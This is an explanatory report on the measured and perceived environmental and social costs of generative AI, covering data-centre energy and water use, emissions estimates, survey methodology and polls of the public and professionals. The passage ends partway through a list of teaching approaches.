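# The environmental and social costs of generative AI: what the public and professionals think, and what has been measured

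## What counts as an environmental or social cost of generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code on request. Its best-known form is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers fit to a very large body of text so that it can generate new text piece by piece. The machines that run generative AI use electricity and water. Companies build it from material that other people wrote or drew, and they rely on people to label and check data. The finished systems affect jobs and the people who use them. "Cost" here means a burden of this kind on the environment or on people, not the price of a subscription.

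### From the keyboard to the data centre and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends the text over the internet to a data centre, a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the last part of this route for Google's Gemini assistant. The request reaches the edge of Google's network, which sends it to an "AI computer", an ordinary host computer with a processor and memory, attached to trays of accelerators. Accelerators are chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the most familiar type is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

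Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The chips process the question's tokens together, then generate the answer one token at a time, with another round of calculation for each. A long answer therefore uses more energy than a short one, and a model that generates pages of intermediate working before it answers uses even more. A machine usually handles requests from many people at once, which keeps its chips busy but means that a meter can't measure the energy used by one question. Google's engineers instead divide the energy their machines use over a day or longer by the number of requests. That total includes the energy used by idle machines kept in reserve for jumps in traffic.

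Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes how modern data centres usually remove this heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates next to the hot equipment and passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, the site uses one extra unit of energy for every two that reach the computers. Cooling water that evaporates counts as water consumption. Water withdrawal is larger because it also includes the water that the site returns.

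Engineers measure energy use in watt-hours (Wh). A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. Cooking a pot of rice for an hour uses a thousand watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), according to the household guide *Tips Appliances*. A short text request is near the low end of that range. Totals for countries are measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a trillion watt-hours.

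Everything on this route is inference, the computation that runs a finished model. Training comes earlier. In training, computers work through the text in bulk and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. The final training run is only part of the work: companies spend many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned versions, according to Ostrovsky. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, combine the two phases in a simplified formula:

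footprint = (energy of training + number of requests × energy per request) × emissions per kWh

Emissions here are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The formula counts emissions from training once, however many people use the model, and adds emissions from inference with every request. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, leave out the manufacture and recycling of the hardware, and the formula has no term for the people involved.

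### Who bears the costs

A tonne of CO2e warms the planet by the same amount wherever the power station is, so the emissions from generative AI affect everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Other burdens are local. Data centres cluster in a few places and draw a great deal of power there, which strains local grids, according to *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Neighbours may also face higher electricity bills, pressure on water supplies, or polluted air where an operator burns gas on site. A large new customer can raise electricity prices on a tight grid but lower them on one with spare capacity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Reducing a local burden can also increase a global one, which a single "footprint" figure would hide. For example, Google's data centres often use water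 for cooling because it saves electricity, so a site that switches to air cooling may use less local water but add to emissions.

Companies pay data workers to label, write, rate or moderate the material used to train and check a model. These workers may face low or irregular pay and the strain of looking at disturbing material for hours at a time.

Another group consists of workers whose tasks AI may take over, and writers, artists and programmers whose work developers may copy into training data. A lost job is clearly a cost to the worker, so a classification based on who bears the cost includes it. Whether it is also a cost to society as a whole is debatable, because an employer or customer may save what the worker loses.

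Finally, users may get bad advice, come to depend on the system, or encounter abusive or biased text. Unlike the other groups, they benefit directly and can, at least in principle, stop using the system, whereas a household next to a data centre cannot opt out of its effects. One person can belong to several of these groups. The burdens are harder to add up because they are measured in tonnes, litres, wages and symptoms, and weighing these against each other requires a value judgement.

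### How the debate began

The debate started among specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions and dollar cost of training several language models. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) credits it with the first such estimate for specific models.

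Strubell and colleagues ran each model for up to a day and sampled the power that the processors drew. They then estimated the energy for full training from the training times that the models' developers had published, added 58% for the overhead of an average data centre, and converted the total to emissions at the average US rate per kWh. They estimated 1,438 pounds of CO2e (about 650 kg) for BERT, a Google language model, and compared this to a flight across the United States. For a language-analysis system of their own, tuning and experimentation produced about 2,000 times the emissions of training it once. The highest figure in their table was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) for a neural architecture search, an automated trial of many model designs. This is roughly the lifetime emissions of five cars, including fuel. They also raised a social concern, that academic researchers could no longer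 afford to take part at such prices, and asked for publicly funded computing that all researchers could share.

Two years later Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's own records, cut the estimate for that search by a factor of 88. Strubell and colleagues had assumed the search used full-size models, but Google's researchers had run it on a small stand-in task. This made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation, and Google's more efficient chips and buildings accounted for the remaining gap. The correction calls for some care because it came from the company whose emissions were in question. But outsiders could easily make the mistake, because the original publication had not made the shortcut obvious. Both teams concluded from such difficulties that developers should publish what their training runs use.

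In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) discussed both the environmental and social costs of making language models larger. Larger models need more computation, and so more energy. They also need more text than anyone can inspect, and text from the web overrepresents the people who post most and feel most welcome there. Models then reproduce the slurs and stereotypes in that text, in prose so fluent that readers credit it with a meaning and an intention it lacks. Bender and colleagues also argued that the risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people". They asked whether residents of the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, or Sudanese people hit by floods should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

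Bender and colleagues repeated the 284-tonne figure a month before the correction appeared. Energy use is also less closely tied to model size than they supposed. Patterson and colleagues found that training GShard, a Google translation model with about 600 billion parameters, took 24,000 kWh, while training OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, took 1,287,000 kWh. GShard needed less energy because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The question of who bears the burden and who benefits does not depend on either number, although its importance depends on how large the burden is.

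These early works dealt mainly with training, although Bender and colleagues warned that inference might greatly outweigh it in the long run. Patterson and colleagues thought inference already used more energy at most companies, but they studied training because it was more isolated and easier to investigate. Attention has since moved to inference, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to the surge in public use. Energy use has also moved "decisively from training to inference", according to the IEA, as quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*. This shift makes outside checking harder. A researcher can roughly estimate the energy of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, if the developer has published them. The energy of inference depends on traffic, answer lengths and how busy the chips are, and the operator holds those records.

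### Measured and perceived costs

A measured cost comes from an instrument, a record or a test, such as a power meter, a payslip or a clinical questionnaire. It also needs a stated system boundary, which lists what the measurement counts. An estimate, like much of the 2019 work, uses assumptions where data are missing. A perceived cost is a burden that people believe in or feel, and researchers find it by asking them. For example, a survey may accurately show that most respondents think chatbots waste water, but it doesn't measure how much water chatbots use.

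The "five cars" figure shows how an estimate can turn into a popular belief. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how it spread. A co-author of the 2019 paper posted the table on Twitter, the post circulated widely, and outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes covered it. People came to treat an estimate for one rare and very large search as the footprint of "training an AI model", although the lowest training figure in the original was 26 pounds. Google and Meta have since reported emissions several times the five-car figure for training whole families of language models. The popular figure was therefore far too high for a typical model in 2019, but it is too low for some of the large models trained since.

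Not every perception should be judged by how well it matches a measurement, though. Someone who fears losing their job in five years is worried about something nobody can measure yet, and neighbours may notice a noise before anyone measures it. People also have to judge whether a burden is fair and whether the benefits justify it, which measurements cannot settle.

### Whom a survey can speak for

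How well a survey measures public opinion depends heavily on how its respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, researchers draw at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses. Because they know each address's chance of selection, they can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. With a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure, if everyone selected takes part.

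A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered. Pollsters call the online versions opt-in samples and recruit for them through advertisements, reward schemes and sign-up pages. Nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included, so the sampling error cannot be calculated. Adding respondents does not help, because a million volunteers can differ from everyone else in the same way that a thousand do. Pollsters adjust the results to match the population on age, education and similar traits, but the volunteers may still differ in other ways. This is a problem for questions about AI, because people who answer online surveys for rewards are probably more comfortable with digital services than their neighbours are. Under the reporting rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026),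 pollsters give a sampling error for probability samples. The association considers a margin of error misleading for opt-in samples, as Langer (2026) reminded its members in *Opt-in Online Research*.

For Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, researchers gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults across three probability panels and three opt-in samples in June and July 2021. They compared the answers with government data on 28 subjects, from voting to health. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. On some subjects the gap was much wider. For example, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points.

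Fraud is another problem. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, describe fraud rates of 15 to 30% as common in opt-in surveys, partly because AI programs can now fill in questionnaires convincingly. Both work for NORC, a research organisation that runs a competing probability panel, so they have an interest in the argument, but a British case supports them. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, a widely reported survey by the polling company YouGov seemed to show young people returning to church, but YouGov later called the research flawed because of apparently fraudulent responses. The sociologist David Voas said in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) that critics had been warning about bogus respondents for most of a year.

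Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most people selected by pollsters never take part, according to Pew Research Center's *Methods 101*, and in the 2021 comparison all three probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, presumably because voters are also more willing to answer surveys. Convenience samples also have legitimate uses. If researchers show an energy label to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, the difference between the halves is evidence of the label's effect, at least among people like those volunteers. Surveys of professionals often have to rely on volunteers because there is no complete list of software developers or AI researchers to draw from. The percentages from those surveys describe only the people who answered.

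## What does the public think about these costs?

Americans became much more concerned about the environmental effects of AI between 2025 and 2026, and most now object to a data centre in their own area. Several large surveys support both findings. The surveys are less clear about how much people know about the subject, or what they would give up to reduce the harm. Their questions are also about "AI" or "data centres" in general, so the answers cover more than generative AI, including the ordinary cloud services that data centres run.

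### Concern about the environment

The clearest measure of change comes from two polls by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC). In September 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 3,154 US adults how concerned they were about the environmental impacts of four industries. For AI, 41% answered "extremely" or "very", 30% "somewhat", and 27% "not very" or "not at all". AP-NORC repeated the poll with 3,424 adults in July 2026, and the share who were extremely or very concerned about AI had risen to 53%, as Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*.

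A second question was whether AI would do more to help or hurt the environment over the next ten years. In 2025, 33% expected more harm, 18% expected more help, 25% thought it would make little difference and 24% weren't sure. By July 2026, the share expecting harm had reached 47%.

NORC built the two samples in the same way, which matters because a change in how pollsters find respondents can by itself produce a jump like this. According to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), both polls combined a panel that NORC recruits at random with a non-probability (opt-in) sample, and used a statistical procedure called TrueNorth to adjust for bias in the opt-in part. The published margins of error are 2.4 and 2.2 points, so the margin for the difference between the polls is √(2.4² + 2.2²), or about 3.3 points, far less than the 12-point rise.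 If the opt-in respondents introduced similar errors in both years, those errors would largely cancel out in the comparison, so the rise is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

The rise also seems specific to AI. Labow found that beliefs about whether climate change is happening and whether people cause it had stayed stable in recent years.

Concern rose most among adults aged 18 to 29. The share who were extremely or very concerned went from 38%, close to other age groups, to 60%, the highest of any group. Figures for a single age group are less precise because they come from fewer people, but even with only 300 people of that age in each poll, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points.

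The gap between Democrats and Republicans who are highly concerned about AI grew from 13 points in 2025 to roughly 25 in 2026. The 2025 gap was the smallest for any of the four industries, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned by 2026, up from about half, compared with about half of independents and 4 in 10 Republicans. Republican concern can have risen by only a few points, so Democrats account for much of the national increase.

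Republicans and Democrats are closer on what to do. About 6 in 10 Americans would limit the number of new data centres, including most Democrats and most Republicans. About two-thirds would require data centres to run on clean energy, including 56% of Republicans and about 8 in 10 Democrats. Most people in both parties also want data centres to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Only about a quarter of adults call data centres extremely or very beneficial for technological progress, and about 2 in 10 say the same of job creation, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders.

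### Data centres close to home

Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults about data centres in January 2026 (*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, 2026) and 10,548 between 20 July and 9 August. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) compares the results. Respondents said whether data centres were "mostly good" or "mostly bad" for five things, and could also answer "neither" or "not sure". The share answering "mostly bad" rose on all five. The table adds the January figures for "mostly good" and "not sure" from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas*.

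| Effect of data centres on | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, August | Mostly good, January | Not sure, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 4% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 6% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 6% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 23% | 27% |

The "not sure" column understates how many people had no opinion in January, because Pew's chart leaves out the 25% of adults who, according to Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, had never heard of data centres. Together with the 17% who were unsure, they make up the roughly four in ten adults who had no view on the environmental effects. By August the share who had never heard of data centres had fallen to 12%, and the share who had heard "a lot" had grown from 25% to 35%, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Americans' views on data centers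 have turned more negative*.

This growth in awareness could explain much of the change in opinion. In January, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*. By August, about 35% of adults had heard a lot and about 53% a little. If people at each level of awareness had kept their January views, the national figure would have risen from 38% to about 46% (0.35 × 67 + 0.53 × 42). It actually rose to 50%, so on this rough calculation greater awareness accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. This doesn't show that hearing about data centres makes people dislike them, because people who already dislike them may follow the news more closely.

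Republicans' views on AI and the environment changed little in the AP-NORC polls, but the share of Republicans who said that data centres harm quality of life nearby rose from 24% to 42%, almost the same increase as nationally. In rural areas, where companies plan most of the new sites, the share who called data centres bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%. Six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats.

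Gallup found even stronger resistance in a March 2026 survey, published in May as *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. It found that 71% of adults opposed building AI data centres in their local area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed, and barely a quarter were in favour. Gallup interviewed a random sample of 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to The Washington Times (2026). It modelled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63%.

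Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, but so did 52% of people who weren't worried, so environmental worry doesn't fully explain the opposition. In April, Gallup asked a separate web panel to give their reasons in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy, and 16% mentioned pollution (including noise). About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned utility bills and other economic harm. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

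Electricity bills look more important when pollsters give people a list of answers. A poll that Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, ran with the pollster TIPP from 28 July to 1 August asked which one of six effects of a large local data centre would concern people most. Higher electricity costs came first with 37%, and strain on the electrical grid second with 21%. The list may not be the only reason these results differ from Gallup's, because Gallup asked its question three months earlier and only of people who had already taken a side. Still, someone who wouldn't mention electricity prices unprompted may well choose them from a list, so neither method gives a definitive ranking of people's worries.

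Wording also affects the level of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed new data centres in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's figure for March was 22 points higher than Annenberg's. Gallup's question mentioned AI, and almost everyone who answered it took a side. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, however, 36% supported new data centres, 32% opposed them and 32% were unsure. Half of respondents backed a plan to build more data centres nationwide, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, but support was lower when the question linked the plan to President Trump. People can support more data centres nationally and still oppose one near their home, but the lower support when Trump was named suggests that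 many haven't settled on a view.

Annenberg's two surveys are the safer guide to the trend, since the same organisation ran both a few months apart. They show the same direction as Pew's. Annenberg also found that opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points while broader views of AI held steady, so that opposition isn't simply a result of growing hostility to AI.

### The environment beside other worries

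In 2025, more Americans expected AI to harm society than the environment. In an AP-NORC poll about the next ten years, 44% thought AI would do more to hurt than help society as a whole, 36% said the same of the US economy, 33% of the environment and 26% of themselves personally. The environmental figure has since risen to 47%, above the 2025 figure for society, but views on society may have changed as well. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in a later AP-NORC poll, from October 2026, and that the worries cross party lines. People might think AI is developing too fast because of power stations, lost jobs or fake videos, so this result doesn't show which cost worries them most.

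*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on individual risks. The team at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 960 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Participants imagined using a fictional chatbot named Waso, which then went wrong in some way. The 24 scenarios, many taken from reported incidents, covered 12 kinds of failure. In one, a person in a dispute over a fence asks for legal advice and Waso cites a local law that doesn't exist. In another, a bored user wants somewhere fun to go and Waso gives them the address, email and phone number of a real person. Eight specialists checked which kind of failure each scenario illustrated.

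Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the output, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that began earlier, in developers' choices. Li and colleagues' main example is the collection and use of data, where much of the harm to privacy and creative work starts. The scenarios for this problem included the leaked phone number and a chatbot that reproduced long passages from a paywalled news article. A person can therefore use a chatbot well and catch its mistakes without knowing whose work or personal details went into it.

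People think of job losses more easily. Li and colleagues describe earlier research on image generators by Oppenlaender and colleagues. Participants generally knew that the technology might displace workers but overlooked legal risks to themselves, such as infringing someone's copyright. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey evidence that nearly two-thirds of the public fear generative AI will spread false information.

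The Carnegie Mellon survey can't show how the environment ranks among these worries, because Li and colleagues left out "resource demands", one of the failures in the classification they started from. Their reason was sensible, since resource demands don't usually show up in a single exchange with a chatbot. News coverage and local building projects probably explain why people are so concerned about a cost they can't see when they use the product. That would fit Pew's finding that people who have heard more about data centres think worse of them. The Carnegie Mellon survey also used a paid online sample, so the wider public may be less aware of chatbot errors than its participants were.

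### Outside the United States

All of these polls are American, and the United States is unusual because it has thousands of data centres and building more of them has become an election issue. Between June and August 2025, AlDakheel and colleagues surveyed 330 Saudi nationals aged 13 and over, 93% of whom used generative AI. Respondents worried about privacy, misinformation, unethical use and job losses, and many thought that relying on the tools would weaken critical thinking and professional skills. Most of these social worries also appear in the American research.

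The environment does not appear among the main concerns in the Saudi survey, although Saudi Arabia is building data centres that will draw several gigawatts. The questionnaire asked people to choose from concerns such as privacy, accuracy, intellectual property, over-reliance and job displacement. The environment isn't among the options that AlDakheel and colleagues describe, so the result doesn't show that Saudis are unconcerned about it. The AP-NORC polls, by contrast, came from an energy institute and were largely about climate and energy.

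The Saudi sample is also weak. The researchers shared the survey link openly and let people pass it on, which they describe as convenience sampling. Nearly half of the respondents lived in the central region, and about two-thirds had a bachelor's degree. The survey shows that some well-educated Saudi users share American worries about privacy and jobs, but it can't be used to estimate the level of concern in the country. To test whether the American rise in environmental concern extends elsewhere, pollsters would need to ask random samples in several countries the same question more than once.

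### What a question about "concern" leaves out

Asking people how concerned they are assumes that they have a view. In AP-NORC's 2025 poll, only about 1% gave no answer when asked how concerned they were about AI's environmental impact. But when the same poll asked whether AI would help or hurt the environment, and gave respondents the option of saying they weren't sure, 24% did. Some people who reported a level of concern evidently had no firm idea whether the effect would be good or bad. People can reasonably worry about something uncertain, but "very concerned" may describe either a well-informed opponent of a local gas turbine or someone who has seen one headline.

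People's concern also doesn't show how much they know. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, more people oppose a local data centre than favour one, but few say they know a lot about data centres. The AP-NORC polls record more concern about AI than about air travel or meat production, but they include no question about how much energy any of the three uses. In 2025, 45% of college graduates were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people who hadn't finished high school, according to EPIC. Graduates may know more about the subject, but they also tend to have different news habits and politics, so this gap doesn't show that concerned people are better informed.

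People can say they are concerned without being willing to act. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, Verasight asked 1,000 people in May 2026 what they would consider doing about a proposed local data centre. About 40% would sign a petition against it, 28% would contact an official to oppose it and 20% would attend a protest, while 37.5% would do nothing. Fewer than one in ten would contact an official in support. These are only intentions, and signing a petition takes little effort. Votes are better evidence that some of the opposition is serious. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres in the 2026 midterm elections.

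People who vote against a nearby data centre may not be willing to pay for a cleaner one or use chatbots less. The popular policies in the 2026 AP-NORC poll all place the immediate cost on companies, though customers might pay some of it later through higher prices. In the 2025 poll, the pollsters randomly assigned each respondent a monthly cost and asked whether they would support a carbon fee that raised their household's energy spending by that amount. Support was 38% at $1 a month, 29% at $20 and 22% at $100. In the same survey, 56% supported a tax that companies would pay on their carbon emissions, 18 points more than supported the household fee even at $1 a month. This suggests that support depends on who pays, though the two questions differ in other ways and neither mentions AI.

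## What do professionals and AI experts think about them?

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, both for the country and for people's working lives, but they are almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about its effect on the environment. Views of generative AI among people who might use it at work vary by profession. Most game artists think it harms their industry, while many software developers use it every day and worry mainly about its mistakes. People in several professions object to it on environmental grounds, though they are usually a minority.

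### AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports how 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions from Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed the adults, who belonged to its randomly recruited panel, in August 2024 and the experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States, worked on AI or related topics, and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Both groups predicted AI's effects over the next 20 years. The table leaves out people who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and some of its figures are sums of rounded percentages.

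| AI's effect on | Experts: positive | Experts: negative | Experts: not sure | Public: positive | Public: negative | Public: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 56% | 15% | 6% | 17% | 35% | 16% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 9% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 13% |
| The economy | 69% | 9% | 4% | 21% | 31% | 22% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 28% | 3% | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| The environment | 36% | 38% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

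The main difference between experts and the public on the environment was that far fewer experts were unsure, so experts were more likely to expect benefit and also more likely to expect harm. Excluding people who were unsure, 38% of experts and 29% of the public expected benefit, while 40% of experts and 36% of the public expected harm. The same adjustment does not narrow the 39-point gap between the two groups' views of AI's effect on the country.

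The experts also disagreed by gender. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 43% of the men and 18% of the women expected AI to benefit the environment, a wider gap than the 16 points between experts and the public. Similarly, 63% of the men and 36% of the women were positive about AI's effect on the country as a whole. About seven in ten of the experts were men, judging by the overall figures, and Pew did not weight their answers because no reliable count of the profession exists. With equal numbers of men and women, the share expecting an environmental benefit would have been about 31% instead of 36%.

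In Pew's survey, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public. The two groups were closer on some other social costs. 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Pew didn't include the environment among the seven concerns it asked about, so the survey can't show where experts would rank it.

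These answers are more than two years old. Public concern about AI's environmental impact has risen sharply since then, and experts' views may have changed too. More recent surveys of experts have asked different questions. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that the threat to humanity's survival, though often in the headlines, is not researchers' main worry.

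Experts' views also depend on where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Tech Brew (2025) describes another survey of AI researchers that found a similar divide over creative work. A quarter of those in industry would let AI companies train on any publicly available data, compared with a fifth of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to say companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

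*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, of whom 102 said they worked at universities and only 9 at leading AI companies. A panel that included many of the people who build AI systems may judge the costs quite differently.

### Game developers

Opinion in the game industry has turned sharply against generative AI. About 2,300 people took part in the Game Developers Conference's annual survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of these, 52% said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. The share who called the impact positive fell from 21% in 2024 to 13% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. The share who saw a mixed impact also fell, from 51% in 2025 to 30% in 2026.

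GDC warns against comparing the results closely with earlier years because it changed the survey in 2026, partly to include more investors, marketers and support staff. That change probably didn't cause the increase, since people in business roles tend to be less critical than those who make the games. GDC reports a 3-point margin of error, but its sample wasn't random. It recruited partly through community outreach, more than half of respondents had attended its conference, and 54% lived in the United States.

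The most critical groups were visual and technical artists (64% negative), game designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Among executives and people in business operations, 19% called the impact positive, nearly three times the share among all respondents.

Use follows a similar pattern. In their jobs, 58% of business professionals used generative AI tools, compared with 30% of those at game studios and 36% overall. Most users used them for research or brainstorming, and only 19% of users generated artwork or other game assets. A senior artist in Ukraine who uses the tools despite objecting to them wrote: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

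GDC also asked what considerations or values guided people's decisions about using the tools, and more than 1,600 replied in their own words. About 30% of the replies opposed any use. The main objections were the source of the training data, energy consumption and the risk to jobs. This is some of the clearest evidence that people in a creative industry think about the environment as well as their own jobs. But GDC used an internal AI tool to sort the replies, and GDC doesn't say how many people raised each objection.

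### Scientists who program

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports counts from a July and August 2025 survey of 868 scientists who write code for their research, nearly all of them in the United States. Those who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, could explain why in writing. Two of the researchers classified the 210 answers and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

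Ethical objections and the wish to learn to program without help each appeared in 45 answers. Respondents also said that they had no need for the tools (42), that the tools saved no time (41) or that they doubted the tools' accuracy (40). The environment was the most common theme among the ethical objections, with 25 mentions, followed by general criticism of AI companies and how they train their models (24). One scientist wrote that the environmental and social impacts weren't worth the small amount of time the tools would save.

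Those 25 mentions make up 12% of the written answers and only 3% of the whole sample. The true level of concern could be higher, because the question didn't mention the environment and the researchers asked only people who didn't regularly use the tools. Regular users may share the concern but use the tools anyway. The sample could also be unusual, since O'Brien and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and online communities and offered participants a prize draw.

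### Teachers and university instructors

Some school teachers limit their use of generative AI because of its environmental impact, but few seem to give it up. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large US school district in spring 2025 for *Relief or displacement?*. The district had encouraged teachers to try the tools, and many welcomed the relief from paperwork and lesson planning. Their doubts were mostly about time, accuracy, accusations of cheating and the loss of their professional judgement, and only "a small subset" raised environmental concerns.

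Dangol and colleagues quote three of these teachers. An elementary school teacher cut back after seeing claims about how much water AI uses. A social studies teacher worried about its carbon footprint, and a science teacher had told colleagues about the water that cools the servers. All three still reported using generative AI: the elementary school teacher a few times a week, the science teacher once a week and the social studies teacher once a month. The district's director of educational technology sent the invitations, so teachers interested in the tools may have been more likely to take part than those who avoided them.

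*Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider range of social concerns among university instructors. About 1,000 instructors at one US university were invited to take part in March 2024, and 178 gave complete responses. In written comments, one instructor objected to "exploiting workers in the training process". Surveys of this kind rarely mention data workers. Another complained that developers had built the models by infringing the rights of scholars and artists, including colleagues on the same campus. A third contrasted the university's green initiatives with its enthusiasm for a technology that uses so much energy and water.

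Lyu and colleagues don't say how many instructors made such comments. The three people they quote on energy and water were all in the group with low trust and high distrust of generative AI in teaching. Its environmental impact may be one reason for their distrust, or people who already dislike the technology may be more likely to notice that impact. Most of the concerns Lyu and colleagues describe are about education itself, such as cheating, weaker critical thinking and extra marking.

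### What design educators could do

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting* (2025), design educators Lupetti, Cavallin and Murray-Rust turn the environmental objection to generative AI into a set of practical choices. They start from a two-day workshop in 2023, where 49 students learned to make images with the commercial generator Midjourney. The students and their teacher produced 11,072 images, and the students put only about 5% of theirs on the shared board where they presented their work. Lupetti and colleagues multiplied the total by a published estimate of the energy needed to generate one image. The result was 32.1 kWh, more than five times what a two-person flat uses in a day. That came to about 0.05 kWh per student per hour, roughly what the researchers assumed a laptop uses.

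The total is a rough estimate, because the energy figure per image came from tests of other models. The amount of waste is more certain, since it comes from a direct count of images, and a teacher could reduce it without banning the tool. Lupetti and colleagues describe five positions an educator might take:

- **Acceptance:** students need to understand AI, and this matters more than the energy it uses. The class still discusses the environmental cost.
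- **Shift:** the class uses smaller or more efficient models, runs them on its own computers, or shares models that others have already trained.
- **Moderation:** students work in groups, get a limited number of attempts, or use the tools only for projects with a clear benefit to society. One example is a project in Mali that used generative AI to create 107 illustrated schoolbooks in Bambara, a local language.
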